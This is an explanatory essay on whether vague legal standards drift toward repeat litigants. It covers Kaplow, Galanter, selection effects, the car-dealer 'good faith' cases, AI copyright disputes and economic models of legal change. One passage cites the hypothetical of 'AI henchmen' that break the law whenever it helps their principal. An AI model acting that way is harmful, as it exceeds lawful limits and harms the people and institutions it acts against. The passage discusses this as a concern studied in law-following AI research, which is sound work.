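# Repeat players and vague legal standards: does open-ended law come to favor the party with the most legal resources?

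## What the question is: rules, standards and parties who keep coming back to court

Many laws state people's duties only in general terms. For example, a driver must take "reasonable care", and a party to a contract must act in "good faith". Nobody can tell from those words alone whether a particular driver or company has broken the law, so an adjudicator (a judge, tribunal or arbitrator) decides when a dispute arises, using both sides' arguments and earlier decisions. Lawyers call such a law a standard, as opposed to a rule, such as a speed limit.

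The two sides in these disputes are often badly matched. An insurer may defend thousands of injury claims, while the person bringing one will probably never bring another. Since the 1970s legal scholars have argued that this difference affects the law itself as well as who wins. A party that litigates often and can plan for the long term may influence what open-ended words come to mean. A standard that a legislature wrote to restrain powerful parties could then come to mean roughly what those parties want.

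### Before or after people act

The legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by when they get most of their content. Lawmakers supply it for a rule before people act, while whoever decides the dispute supplies it for a standard afterward. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, used pollution as an example. A law might list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, or it might forbid releasing "hazardous" substances and leave a court to decide after a release whether the substance was hazardous.

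This makes the distinction between rules and standards a matter of degree. It depends on how much of the law's content the parties and the adjudicator can work out in advance, wherever that content comes from, so the law's wording matters less than one might think. Suppose everyone knows that courts will rely on a recent government study of dangerous chemicals. A law that uses only the word "hazardous" then works almost as if it contained the study's list, and Kaplow counts it as rule-like.

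Timing is also separate from detail. Standards are not necessarily subtler than rules, even though they let a judge take everything into account, because, as Kaplow points out, judges and litigants have limited time and money. In an ordinary negligence case with modest stakes, nobody commissions extensive expert studies. A tax code, which is mostly rules, distinguishes far more situations than a jury would if simply asked what tax seemed appropriate.

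Suppose a law requires warehouse operators to take "reasonable precautions" against injuries. Under this standard, each operator has to guess what a court will think, and each court has to work out which precautions were reasonable. The legislature could instead have written a rule listing the barriers, lighting and vehicle speeds it wanted. It would have had to pay for a study of warehouse accidents first, but only once, and the rule would then be easier to apply because managers and judges could look up the list.

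In a simple version of the comparison, let *F* be the extra cost of writing the rule, *s* the average saving each time someone consults or applies it, and *n* the number of times that happens. The rule is cheaper when *n* × *s* is greater than *F*. With invented figures of $300,000 for *F* and $1,000 for *s*, the rule breaks even at 300 uses. Kaplow adds a benefit not counted here: people can learn a rule more cheaply and more accurately, so more of them comply, and fewer give up harmless activities for fear of liability. He concludes that rules suit frequent activities, like the disposal of dry-cleaning fluid, and that standards suit situations so varied that any particular one may never come up. Frequency here means how often the activity occurs. A short list of reported cases therefore doesn't show that a rule would be wasted, because a good rule can guide thousands of people who never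 go to court.

Standards become more specific as courts apply them, though. A precedent is a decided case that influences later decisions, and Kaplow describes it as converting a standard into a rule, perhaps only partly. If an appeals court holds that a warehouse with painted walkways but no physical barriers took "reasonable precautions", every operator now knows something about barriers that wasn't in the statute, and to that extent the court has made a rule. Kaplow is not especially keen on this way of making rules. Somebody still has to bear the expense of working out the answer, people go without guidance in the meantime, and the court may learn less from one case than it would from a study.

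Courts can also undo the conversion of a standard into a rule. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), the US Supreme Court held that a driver at a railroad crossing who could not otherwise be sure that no train was near had to stop and get out of the car. That was close to a rule, and it suited railroads. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, the Court retreated and let a jury decide whether the driver had used reasonable caution. The word "drift" is best reserved for a lasting movement of a standard's accepted meaning toward the reading that one kind of party prefers, and the change in *Goodman* seems too short-lived to qualify.

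Drift can be hard to notice while it is happening. Someone usually has to amend or overrule a rule openly to change it, but a standard, as Kaplow observes, can change implicitly. The warehouse statute will still contain the same two words twenty years after it passes, even if their meaning has changed.

Kaplow mostly analyzes how much it costs to give a law its content, and when. He says less about who does the work. An agency or a legislature pays for the study behind a rule. Under a standard, the litigants supply much of the evidence and nearly all of the argument, and they may not have the same reasons to invest in it. Kaplow remarks that lavish effort on a single case is rarely worthwhile unless the case will set a precedent. This point about the legal system as a whole also applies to the parties, because a party that will have to live under the precedent has a reason to spend that its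 opponent may lack.

### Who comes back to court

The standard account of this difference is Marc Galanter's 1974 essay *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*. Most analyses of a legal system start with its rules and work down to the people affected, but Galanter started with the people. He called those who go to court only occasionally "one-shotters", such as the spouse in a divorce, the person hurt in a car accident or the defendant in a criminal trial. He called those who take part in many similar cases over time "repeat players", such as the insurance company, the prosecutor or the finance company.

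To be a repeat player in Galanter's full sense, a party must have had many similar disputes and expect more, have little at stake in any one of them, and have the resources to pursue its long-run interests. A one-shotter cannot manage a claim as routine business, because the claim is either very large for its owner, as with a serious injury, or too small to be worth the cost of enforcing, as when a grocer gives a shopper short weight.

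In the warehouse example, one operator faces a claim from an injured person and expects 100 similar claims after it. Each claim is worth $100,000 to a claimant who wins. A trial costs each side $20,000, but the operator has more at stake. The $100,000 may be the most the claimant ever has at stake in court, and she has no financial stake in what "reasonable precautions" means in later cases, though she may care for other reasons. For the operator, the later claims add up to as much as $10 million, and the court's interpretation of the phrase in this case could affect all of them.

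Galanter explicitly declines to equate repeat players with the rich and one-shotters with the poor. His own counterexample is the destitute alcoholic whom the police arrest again and again, who is in court more often than most companies but has no means of bargaining in the short run, let alone planning for the long run. A wealthy person on trial for a crime is a one-shotter, with excellent lawyers but no stake in the next defendant's case. Welfare recipients deal with the same agency every month but may be able to afford only one attempt at litigation. A government is about as pure a repeat player as there is, and it sometimes takes the side of people with very little.

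The two divisions overlap. Galanter wrote that most repeat players in the United States are larger, richer and more powerful than most one-shotters, and that parties with other advantages tend to become repeat players and gain further from it. But his argument is about the repeat player's position, which comes in degrees and depends on who is on the other side. His examples include unions against companies and regulators against the firms they regulate, where both sides will be back in court. If a union paid for the warehouse claims, the operator would face an opponent with its own interest in the next 100 cases, and it is much less obvious which side the law would come to favor, if either.

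### Three claims to check separately

People who say that the law favors strong parties may mean any of several things. Three of them are easy to run together:

1. Parties with more resources win more of their cases.
2. They shape what the standard means, so that it drifts toward their reading.
3. Their own practices come to count as compliance with it.

Each of the three claims could be true of a given standard while the other two are false, and each needs different evidence. A reader assessing a real standard can check them one at a time.

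To test the claim about winning, we would compare how often different kinds of party win, or how much they recover, in cases of similar strength. Raw figures are easier to find. Galanter cites a sample of 7,900 civil cases in three American cities. Businesses and government bodies brought almost six in ten of these cases, and won more and lost less than individual plaintiffs did. This fits the claim but is weak evidence for it. A lender may win simply because the borrower owes the money, and lenders also write their loans with the law in mind.

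Even a perfect comparison of win rates would not show whether the meaning of the law had changed. By Galanter's account, only a small fraction of litigation involves any disagreement about what the law is or ought to be; the rest is about facts, proof and money. Suppose our operator defeats 80 of its 100 later claims, and a rival with the same precautions but worse lawyers would have defeated 60. The operator has a real and arguably unjust advantage, but the meaning of "reasonable precautions" could have stayed the same throughout.

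To test the claim about meaning, we can ask whether courts would judge the same facts differently over time. For example, they might have found the precautions in the warehouse with painted walkways and no barriers insufficient in the law's first year but sufficient twenty years later. A lasting change in the operators' favor would be evidence of drift, but it wouldn't show that the operators caused it. Vehicles that stop by themselves may have made barriers less useful. Galanter thought that legal tradition, outside ideas and judges' preferences all shape the law, and he did not present the parties' strategic position as the main influence. The evidence that repeat players caused the drift would be better if the change came through cases they chose to fight, or at least if it were stronger where only one side had a long-run interest.

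Claimants can even win often while the law develops against them. Catherine Albiston (1999), in *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process*, studied judicial opinions on the Family and Medical Leave Act, a US statute that gives employees a right to take leave, and described a paradox of "losing by winning". An employee who uses the law successfully often drops out of the record from which judges work out what the right means. The former federal judge Nancy Gertner (2012), in *Losers' Rules*, made a related point about discrimination suits. Employers have every incentive to settle the strong claims and litigate the weak ones, so over time the interpretations come to favor employers. In the warehouse example, 90 of the 100 claimants might receive money while all ten court decisions favored the operator. Whether the law seemed to work well for injured people would then depend on whether one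 counted the payouts or read the opinions.

The evidence for or against the claim about compliance lies in the reasons that courts give. A judge might ask whether the operator's precautions made injuries less likely, or only whether the operator had a safety manual, a training course and an incident form, as other operators do. Scholars call it legal endogeneity when regulated organizations' own practices become the courts' idea of compliance. The courts' reasons would support the claim if they showed that the practice came first and the courts approved it later, with little inquiry into whether it works.

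This can happen without any clever litigation. Operators might adopt the manual to please their insurers, and judges might then accept it because it looks professional and everyone has one. Once everybody knows that courts will accept the manual, the standard has in effect become a rule. The manual then plays the same role as the government study in Kaplow's example, except that the industry wrote it. The resulting rule may be a good one, since warehouse operators know a good deal about warehouses. But the industry writing the rule is a different problem from claimants losing in court, and better lawyers for claimants might do little to fix it.

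### When one side has the better AI

Much AI safety research aims to build intent-aligned agents, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* describes as agents that reliably act as their principals intended. The principal is the person or organization whose instructions the system carries out. Suppose that this research succeeds completely, and that the warehouse operator's AI has superhuman legal reasoning, meaning that it can find, predict and argue legal positions better than the best human lawyers. The operator can then use all of that ability. A Lawfare article warns of "AI henchmen" that would break the law whenever it helped their principal, and O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose agents that are loyal only within the law. But it is legal to argue for a favorable reading of "reasonable precautions", so a law-following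 agent could do it as well as a henchman could. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* similarly concedes that clever AIs will be good at finding loopholes, which are legal by definition. Standards are a common answer to parties who find every gap in a rule. According to *Can we rely on law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a partly unspecified law deters people from inventing new edge cases but moves authority from the lawmaker to the judge. If standards are the remedy, a great deal depends on who is best at persuading the judge. The judge may also be an AI. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents both to bring cases and to interpret the law, with a few underlying models behind most of them.

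## How to tell which disputes will become precedent

A judge, whether human or AI, can interpret a standard only in disputes that reach judgment, and most end earlier, usually because the parties settle or one of them gives up. If a repeat player has more control than its opponents over which disputes end early, it can influence the law even when every judge is impartial and both sides have equally good lawyers.

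### What repeat players can do

Galanter listed nine advantages of repeat players, and the first five mostly help with the dispute at hand. A repeat player has done this before, so it can plan ahead by writing the form contract, asking for the security deposit and keeping the right records. It has expertise and specialists, so each new case costs it little to start. It also gets to know the people who run the courts. In one study of debt collection, a court clerk spread out the heavy users' cases so that one or two of them appeared each day, and became readier to accept their version of events than that of debtors who were strangers. A repeat player has a reputation to protect, which makes its threats to go to trial believable, though one-shotters sometimes have the advantage here because someone who will never deal with the company again can fight hard without fear of reprisal. Finally,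 a repeat player such as our warehouse operator can risk losing some cases if it does well on average, while a claimant with a single claim may take a poor offer rather than risk getting nothing.

The other four advantages concern the law itself. Repeat players can lobby for the rules they want. They can also pursue those rules through litigation, which is what "playing for rules" means here. They know from experience which legal changes will matter in practice. The operator might accept losing an argument about whether its duty to workers is "fundamental" if it wins the one about whether it must install barriers. Finally, repeat players can spend what it takes to make a favorable rule effective. One-shotters often can't do this even after winning. In a survey of successful individual plaintiffs in two Manhattan small claims courts, only half of those with a judgment collected it.

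Playing for rules, or litigating to shape later decisions, matters most for what a standard comes to mean. Galanter divided the outcome of a case into a tangible part, such as who pays whom, and a rule part, which is its effect on later cases. A one-shotter wants as much as possible of the tangible part, while a repeat player wants to do well over the whole series of cases and so may give up money now for better law later. This can work even if the court doesn't admit to making law, as long as its decision influences later ones in a way the repeat player can predict.

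Galanter therefore expected repeat players to settle when they feared a bad ruling, and to go to trial or appeal when they expected a good one. One-shotters would be willing to give up the chance of making good law for money. He concluded that the cases capable of influencing later ones would be relatively skewed in favor of repeat players.

### The operator's arithmetic

As before, a winning claim in the warehouse case is worth $100,000 and a trial costs each side $20,000. Suppose that a loss for the operator would add $5,000 to the expected cost of each of 100 later claims against the operator, and that a win would subtract $5,000 from each. Either result would then change the operator's expected costs on later claims by $500,000, five times the value of a winning claim. Suppose also that both sides agree on the claimant's chance of winning and care only about money.

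| | Claimant has a 70% chance | Claimant has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Damages the operator expects to pay | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| Operator's trial costs | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected effect on later claims | $200,000 cost | $200,000 saving |
| Operator's total from going to trial | $290,000 cost | $150,000 gain |
| Least the claimant will accept | $50,000 | $10,000 |

With the strong claim, the operator will pay up to $290,000 to avoid a trial and the claimant will take anything above $50,000, so they should settle. With the weak claim, the operator would rather go to trial than pay any settlement. The claimant goes ahead too, because a trial is worth $10,000 to her on average.

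Now suppose there are equal numbers of strong and weak claims. If all of them went to trial, the operator would win half. But the courts see only the weak ones, and the operator wins 70% of those. Even if each judge decided correctly on the evidence, anyone who took the published decisions for a fair sample would conclude that operators usually take reasonable precautions. This distortion, called a selection effect, arises because the disputes courts decide are not a random sample of all disputes.

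An operator with no later claims to worry about would settle both claims, paying up to $90,000 on the strong one and up to $50,000 on the weak one. The operator in this example takes the weak claim to trial because it cares about precedent. Almost any defendant would pay to end a strong claim, so refusing a cheap settlement of a weak one is better evidence that a defendant is playing for rules, though it may also refuse to discourage other claims.

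A trial costs the two sides $40,000 together, so they will settle unless the operator expects to gain more than that from the effect on later claims. It expects to gain that much when the claimant's chance of winning is below 46%. If her chance is below 20%, the claim isn't worth her own trial costs and she drops it. So only claims with a chance of winning between 20% and 46% go to trial.

Real disputes are less tidy, even when the two sides agree about the odds. A claimant who understood the operator's position would hold out for far more than $50,000. If she got it and other people heard, they would ask for the same. Galanter noted that settlements can become a kind of informal precedent when claimants' lawyers share information, as he had heard they did in car accident cases. That gives the operator a reason to insist on confidentiality.

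Some claimants also want a ruling. In a survey of Detroit residents cited by Galanter, 31% of those whose most serious problem was discrimination said they had sought justice or a vindication of their legal rights, compared with 4% of those whose problem was an expensive purchase and none of those with a landlord-tenant problem. We might expect discrimination claimants to be harder to buy off, although the legal system can make it difficult to refuse a settlement. One lawyer reported that when his client would not negotiate a settlement, the judge appointed a psychiatrist to examine the client.

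The operator may not follow its own long-run interest either. Insurance companies sometimes take large cases to trial when settling would be better for the company, because agreeing to settle could damage somebody's career. A claims manager might reasonably hesitate to sign a check for $290,000 to settle a $100,000 claim.

Wins and losses also differ in how much they affect later cases. A ruling that a fairly careful warehouse took reasonable precautions does little to help a careless one, but a ruling against the careful warehouse makes every careless one harder to defend. An operator that tries only its best cases may therefore win most of them and still suffer from the few it loses. It gains most when a court rejects a weak claim with a broad statement, for example that barriers are unnecessary wherever there are painted walkways. If the court says only that this claimant ignored a warning,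 the decision hardly changes what counts as "reasonable precautions."

Galanter claimed only that repeat players have better opportunities to bring on promising cases and prevent unpromising ones. This matters because legal tradition, judges' preferences and the other influences he acknowledged can operate only once somebody brings a case. He said the law might still develop in one-shotters' favor, but that they might then fail to benefit from it.

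### Who is on the other side

How much control a repeat player has depends on its opponent and on who starts the case. Galanter sorted litigation into four pairings, based on whether each side is a repeat player or a one-shotter. When two one-shotters are in court, as in a custody fight or a quarrel between neighbors, they may feel strongly about the case, but neither has much interest in the long-term state of the law, so he expected few appeals and little spending on developing the law.

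In most litigation, a repeat player brings a case against a one-shotter, as when a finance company sues a debtor, a landlord sues a tenant, or a prosecutor charges someone with a crime. Much of this litigation is routine processing. The repeat player can keep a bad case out of court by not filing it.

One-shotters sue repeat players less often. Injury claims are the main exception, because a lawyer may take the case for a share of the winnings. Other such suits tend to come from people whose relationship with an organization has broken down, such as a fired employee or a car dealer who has lost a franchise. A defendant like our warehouse operator cares about the legal rule a case might set, while the claimant generally doesn't. But the defendant can't choose who sues it, and it has to pay to settle the cases it wants to keep from judgment.

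Galanter expected repeat players to litigate little against each other, because those that need each other, such as a company and a union, usually resolve disputes in other ways. The exceptions include disputes with governments, where neither side can walk away, and disputes over principle, such as those about church and state. When repeat players do litigate, he expected them to spend heavily on legal argument and appeal often, and the law to develop quickly.

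The warehouse figures suggest that an evenly matched opponent would end the operator's easy wins and get more money, but would not get a precedent. Suppose a union paid for the claims and had the same $5,000 interest as the operator in each of the 100 later ones. It would drop the weak claim, because a trial would leave it $190,000 worse off on average. It would still settle the strong claim, but for at least $250,000.

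### Car dealers and "good faith"

The founding study of this kind of selection, Stewart Macaulay's *Law and the Balance of Power* (1966), examined American car dealers' attempts to find a legal remedy for what they considered unfair treatment by manufacturers. The average dealer had invested about $118,000, according to a congressional report cited in Martin's *The Judicial Treatment of the Automobile Dealer Franchise Act* (1963). Most courts nevertheless let manufacturers write franchises that the manufacturers could end at will, so a dealer who feared losing that investment could hardly refuse unwanted cars and parts.

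In 1956 Congress passed a law, which Macaulay called the Good Faith Act, that let car dealers sue a manufacturer for failing to act in "good faith". One of its stated purposes was to balance the power "now heavily weighted in favor of automobile manufacturers". The text, published by GovInfo, defines good faith as a duty to act "in a fair and equitable manner" so as to guarantee the other party freedom from coercion and intimidation. Under the Act, persuasion, urging and argument do not by themselves show a lack of good faith.

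Much depended on the meaning of the words "so as" in the Act. *Trade Regulation* (Chaifetz, 1967) explains that manufacturers argued these words limited the duty, so that a dealer had to prove coercion. Dealers argued that coercion was only one example of unfairness. They pointed out that the Act also let a manufacturer defend itself by showing that the dealer had acted in bad faith. Few dealers could coerce a car manufacturer, they reasoned, so bad faith had to include something milder.

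In a passage that Galanter quotes, Macaulay explained that a case might be a major matter for a dealer who had lost a franchise but rarely threatened the manufacturer with significant liability. The manufacturer wanted to know what its field staff could do in future, so it could justify spending, for example, $40,000 on lawyers' time in a case it could have settled for $10,000. In that example, playing for rules cost an extra $30,000. A dealer's lawyer, who might be working for a share of the winnings, could justify only a limited amount of time.

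Manufacturers also had more experienced lawyers, who improved the same basic brief from case to case, while a dealer's lawyer usually started with no background in the Act. The manufacturer's lawyers could even change how the company kept records to prepare for the next suit. The manufacturer could also settle cases where the facts favored the dealer, and defend and appeal the rest. Macaulay concluded that the net effect was a sequence of cases favorable to the manufacturers.

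The results fit his account. Martin reported that by 1963 manufacturers had won practically every case. One exception was a rural dealer who persuaded a jury to award him $20,000, but an appeals court reversed that judgment. Chaifetz found that no court accepted the dealers' reading of "good faith" in the Act's first decade, and that no dealer won in an appeals court until 1966.

But the legislative history could also explain why courts required coercion. The House committee wrote in its report on the bill that the guarantee against coercion qualified the words "fair and equitable", and the committee's chairman confirmed this on the House floor. The courts relied on that history. Chaifetz thought that they had accepted the manufacturers' argument much too quickly, but a judge could have relied on the same report even in a case with excellent facts for the dealer. Selection is therefore not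 needed to explain the coercion requirement, though more sympathetic dealers might have made the courts look harder at the alternative.

Selection seems to better explain what the courts then counted as coercion. In an early case, General Motors canceled a franchise after asking the dealer for nearly eighteen months to provide adequate premises. It is hard to see bad faith in that, and the decision helped establish that manufacturers could insist on their contract rights. Later dealers had more sympathetic cases. A Ford representative told one of them, "If you don't want that truck, you don't want to be a Ford dealer." The dealer took the truck, sold it at a loss and later lost the franchise anyway. A jury sided with him, but the trial judge set aside the verdict and ruled for Ford. The appeals court agreed in 1964 because the dealer had not proved that the truck incident caused the termination.

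The dealers' first appellate victory fits the selection account poorly. The dealer in that case said that executives of a Volkswagen distributor had demanded a one-third interest in a new business that would replace his. A defendant seeking favorable precedent should have settled. The distributor appealed instead, and the court gave dealers a useful test that distinguished demands that benefit only the manufacturer from demands, such as better service, that benefit both sides. Perhaps the distributor misjudged its chances. It also had no particular reason to pay for a settlement that would protect Ford and General Motors from an unfavorable precedent.

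The coercion requirement lasted. In a later appellate opinion published by Justia, a dealer won after Leyland supplied too few Triumphs to try to make it accept Rovers and Land Rovers, but the court still judged good faith in the context of coercion. Whether this counts as drift depends partly on the definition, because the courts mostly adopted the manufacturers' reading early and kept it, rather than shifting toward it over time.

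Macaulay also showed how pressure to change the formal rules can lead to informal procedures. Manufacturers introduced new safeguards for dealers who faced cancellation and revised their franchise agreements, and these concessions helped dealers more than their lawsuits did. A follow-up study, *The More Things Change…* (1996), found more litigation in the car industry since the early 1970s, but also found that the manufacturers' dominance and the growth of arbitration had dampened it. Chrysler at one point put a clause in its franchise agreement that sent all disputes to arbitration, where they would create no court precedent. The dealers' national association fought such clauses, and Chrysler made arbitration optional, after which about four dealers chose it.

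### What to look for in a docket

A docket, a court's list of the filings and orders in a case, can show signs that a party is selecting which disputes become precedent, but each sign also has ordinary explanations.

| Tool | Effect on precedent | Sign in the docket | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | The court never rules | A joint dismissal soon after the claimant wins an important motion | Both sides have learned that the claim is strong |
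| Confidentiality | Later claimants do not learn the price or see the evidence | Sealed filings, or a dismissal that gives no terms | Medical privacy or trade secrets |
| Choice of appeal | Higher courts see only the defeats that a party thinks it can reverse | One side appeals few of its defeats, or withdraws an appeal late | Appeals are expensive |
| Choice of forum | A favorable court rules first | Many filings in one court, or repeated motions to transfer | The witnesses or the business are there |
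| Vacating a judgment on settlement | An existing decision loses its force as precedent | A joint request to vacate alongside the settlement | The loser fears that the judgment will bind it in a related suit |

Vacating a judgment cancels it. Lawyers may still persuade another judge with the opinion, but it no longer has authority. In *U.S. Bancorp v. Bonner Mall* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that a settlement does not ordinarily justify vacating the judgment under appeal. A party that wants to avoid a bad federal precedent is therefore better off settling before the court rules.

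A party with many cases can do more than pick a friendly court. It can emphasize different issues in different courts, stall some cases while it pushes others, and create a conflict between lower courts so that a higher one is more likely to step in. We would have to compare the party's dockets to detect this strategy, since each case may look normal by itself.

Choosing appeals selectively may help a party less than expected. Galanter cites figures on the Solicitor General, who represents the US government in the Supreme Court and approved appeals in only a tenth of the government's appealable defeats. The government's opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70% of the appeals it brought, but appellants in general won about two thirds. Its advantage was much larger when the other side appealed. It won 56% of those cases in 1964–66, although a party in that position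 would normally lose. The government had not chosen those cases, so its skill and its good standing with the justices probably mattered more than its choice of appeals. Careful selection might still have affected which legal questions the Court answered, which win rates don't measure.

To test for selection in the warehouse cases, we would start with all the claims, including those that never reached a court, because a claim settled before suit leaves no docket. Someone who did not know the outcomes would rate the strength of each claim. We could then check whether the operator went to trial on weak claims more often than a defendant with no later claims did. If both settled the strong claims and only the operator kept fighting the weak ones, playing for rules would be a good explanation.

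### The AI copyright cases

Copyright law offers a current test. American courts use the "fair use" standard to decide when someone may use a protected work without permission, weighing factors such as the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original. In 2025 and 2026, two disputes about training AI on copyrighted material took different routes.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company that makes the AI model Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training the model on their books was fair use, but he left for trial the claim that Anthropic had kept pirated copies in a central library. The parties then settled for $1.5 billion. The court gave final approval on July 20, 2026, and the first payments were expected the week of November 23, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. The court set aside about $101.5 million for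 the authors' lawyers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*.

The settlement is poor evidence that Anthropic was trying to shape precedent, although it resembles case selection. Anthropic had a favorable ruling on training, and it paid to end the claim on which it was exposed before an appeals court could consider either. But US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant willfully infringes, and the case covered several hundred thousand books. A company with no interest in later cases would also have had ample reason to settle, just as the operator with no later claims settles the strong one. Anthropic was also not a repeat player in Galanter's full sense, because it had so much at stake in a single case. The authors had their own reasons to accept a guaranteed payment.

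The legal effect was also limited, because a trial judge's ruling on fair use does not bind other judges. A class settlement needs a judge's approval, so the amount is public. Other copyright owners can use the $1.5 billion figure in their own negotiations, even though the settlement resolved no question of law.

The first appellate precedent came from a case against a much smaller defendant. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, sued Ross Intelligence, a startup that had built a competing search tool using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of the legal points in a case). Thomson Reuters won in the trial court in February 2025, and the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling on September 29, 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling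 on whether AI training can be fair use.

Thomson Reuters, an established company, defeated Ross, a startup that was already defunct, and obtained a precedent in the process. Ross brought the appeal, as Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* notes, and did so before the case was over. An appeal at that stage generally needs the judges' permission, so the courts also helped select this case. Thomson Reuters was defending its win, and this sequence doesn't show that it chose Ross in order to make law.

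People with an interest in the standard already disagree about how far the decision in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* reaches. Madigan (2026), writing for a copyright owners' group in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, treats it as a warning to companies that build generative models. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court did fair use a disservice. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports that the court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case". Later defendants who do not compete directly with the copyright owner may use that phrase to argue that the decision does not apply to them.

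The largest AI developers have far more at stake in fair use than Ross did, but they could not prevent this precedent by settling their own cases. Volkswagen's distributor had created a similar problem for Ford and General Motors. A repeat player can keep a bad case from reaching judgment only if it is a party or can persuade the parties to stop, so it has less control over a standard that many other defendants also depend on. The Third Circuit's decision now binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. It would be better evidence of selection if the developers turned down cheap settlements in their own cases where their facts were good, especially in courts that the decision does not bind.

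## How to predict the direction in which a standard will move

A repeat player that can influence which disputes reach judgment may be able to move a standard in its favor, but other forces may push the other way. Economists have several models of how litigation changes law, and their predictions differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about who cares about later cases and who knows the facts of the present one. Someone who knows which assumptions fit a particular standard can make a reasonable guess about which way it will move.

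### Who would pay to change the law

The earliest models were optimistic. Paul Rubin and George Priest argued separately in 1977 that litigation tends to weed out inefficient law, even if judges don't care about efficiency. A law is inefficient if it costs people more in total than some alternative would. Rubin (1998), in *Judge Made Law*, explains that an inefficient rule costs one side more than it saves the other. When the parties expect to face the same rule again, settling one case doesn't eliminate that difference.

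Suppose courts currently hold that "reasonable precautions" do not include barriers. Over the coming years, barriers would cost our warehouse operator $200,000 and save its workers $500,000 in injuries. A union represents the workers' long-run interest. A trial still costs each side $20,000, and a court that hears the question has a 50% chance of changing the law. Leaving aside the damages in the case itself, the operator would pay at most $120,000 to avoid a trial, and the union would want at least $230,000 to settle. So they go to trial, and sooner or later some court requires barriers.

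The operator would now like to change the law back, but it expects to gain only $80,000 from another trial, after costs, and the union would pay up to $270,000 to avoid one. They settle, and the barriers stay. The cheaper reading would last even if judges decided at random, because the parties bring the more expensive one back to court.

Priest's version works without a union. Inefficient law causes more accidents or worse ones, which lead to more disputes over more money, and disputes with more at stake are more likely to reach trial. But Miceli (2008), in *Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits*, points out that a law that gives claimants little chance of winning also makes their claims cheap to settle, so a bad law may produce more disputes but fewer trials. William Landes and Richard Posner had earlier objected, as Rubin also recounts, that a failed challenge can strengthen a precedent,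 so a party that dislikes a rule takes a risk by attacking it.

Removing the union creates a larger problem. An injured worker cares about her own claim, so nobody takes into account the $500,000 that barriers would save other workers. While the law does not require barriers, the operator pays to settle, and no court reconsiders the rule. If the law does require them, the operator refuses to settle and goes to trial until some court drops the requirement. The costs are the same as before and judges still decide by coin flip, but the law now moves toward the more expensive reading, under which barriers are not required.

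Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1982 that law could come to favor whichever side can most easily organize and pay for litigation, whether or not the result is efficient. Economists call theories of this kind bidding models. Rubin largely accepted Hirshleifer's criticism, and in *Common Law and Statute Law* (1982) he argued that interest groups can use courts much as they use legislatures.

The party willing to spend the most on shaping a standard need not be a company. Rubin and Martin Bailey later argued that the lawyers who represent injured people shaped modern American injury law. A lawyer who brings hundreds of warehouse claims has a continuing interest in what "reasonable precautions" means, even if none of the clients will ever sue again. That lawyer could partly replace the missing union, although a lawyer's interest in fees does not always match workers' interest in safety.

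### Why close cases might leave a standard where it is

By 1980 Priest himself doubted that litigation would select efficient rules. He argued in *Selective Characteristics of Litigation* (1980) that the disputes most likely to reach judgment are the ones whose outcome is hardest to predict. He and Benjamin Klein developed the idea into a formal theory, *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). It relies on a condition for trial that earlier economists had worked out:

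(*Pp* − *Pd*) × *J* > *C*

*Pp* and *Pd* are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win. *J* is the amount the court would award, and *C* is the two sides' combined trial costs, assuming that settling costs nothing. Some papers use *Pd* for the chance that the defendant will win, so it is worth checking the definition before borrowing a formula. When the condition holds, the least the plaintiff will accept is more than the most the defendant will pay, so no settlement can satisfy both.

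For the warehouse claim, *J* is $100,000 and *C* is $40,000. The case goes to trial only if the claimant rates her chances more than 40 percentage points higher than the operator does. If they agree on her chances, they settle, whether the claim is strong or weak. In the earlier settlement calculation, the two sides agreed on her chances but still went to trial over the weak claim, because the operator cared about later cases. The simple condition leaves out the effect on later cases because it uses the same *J* for both sides.

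Large disagreements about the plaintiff's chances are most likely in close cases. Priest and Klein pictured all disputes along a line, ordered by how careful the defendant was, with the legal standard at one point on it. Each side estimates, with some error, where its case falls. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee's 2025 review of the theory, gives an example in which the two estimates differ by one standard deviation, a typical error. If the plaintiff places the case exactly at the standard and the defendant places it on the safer side, the plaintiff puts the plaintiff's chances at 50% and the defendant puts them at 16%. If both estimates are two standard deviations further toward safety, the figures are about 2% and 0.1%. The two sides disagree about the facts by the same amount in both cases, but their disagreement about the odds shrinks from 34 percentage points to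 about 2.

The warehouse claim would not go to trial even with a 34-point gap. It would if the claim were worth $200,000, because a 20-point gap would then be enough.

If the cases that courts try cluster around the standard, about half should fall on each side of it, so plaintiffs should win about half. The law would then have no tendency to move in favor of either side. Hylton (2005), in *Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution*, compares the result to a random walk, in which each step is as likely to favor plaintiffs as defendants.

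Priest and Klein offer the best theoretical reason to doubt that standards drift toward repeat players, but it depends on the two sides having equal stakes. They expected plaintiffs to win less than half of trials if the defendant has more to lose than the plaintiff has to gain. So their theory also suggests a tilt toward a repeat player who faces a one-shotter.

### When only one side knows what happened

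Hylton showed that a vague standard can come to favor one side even if both sides have equal stakes and judges are unbiased. It is enough that only one side knows whether the defendant met the standard.

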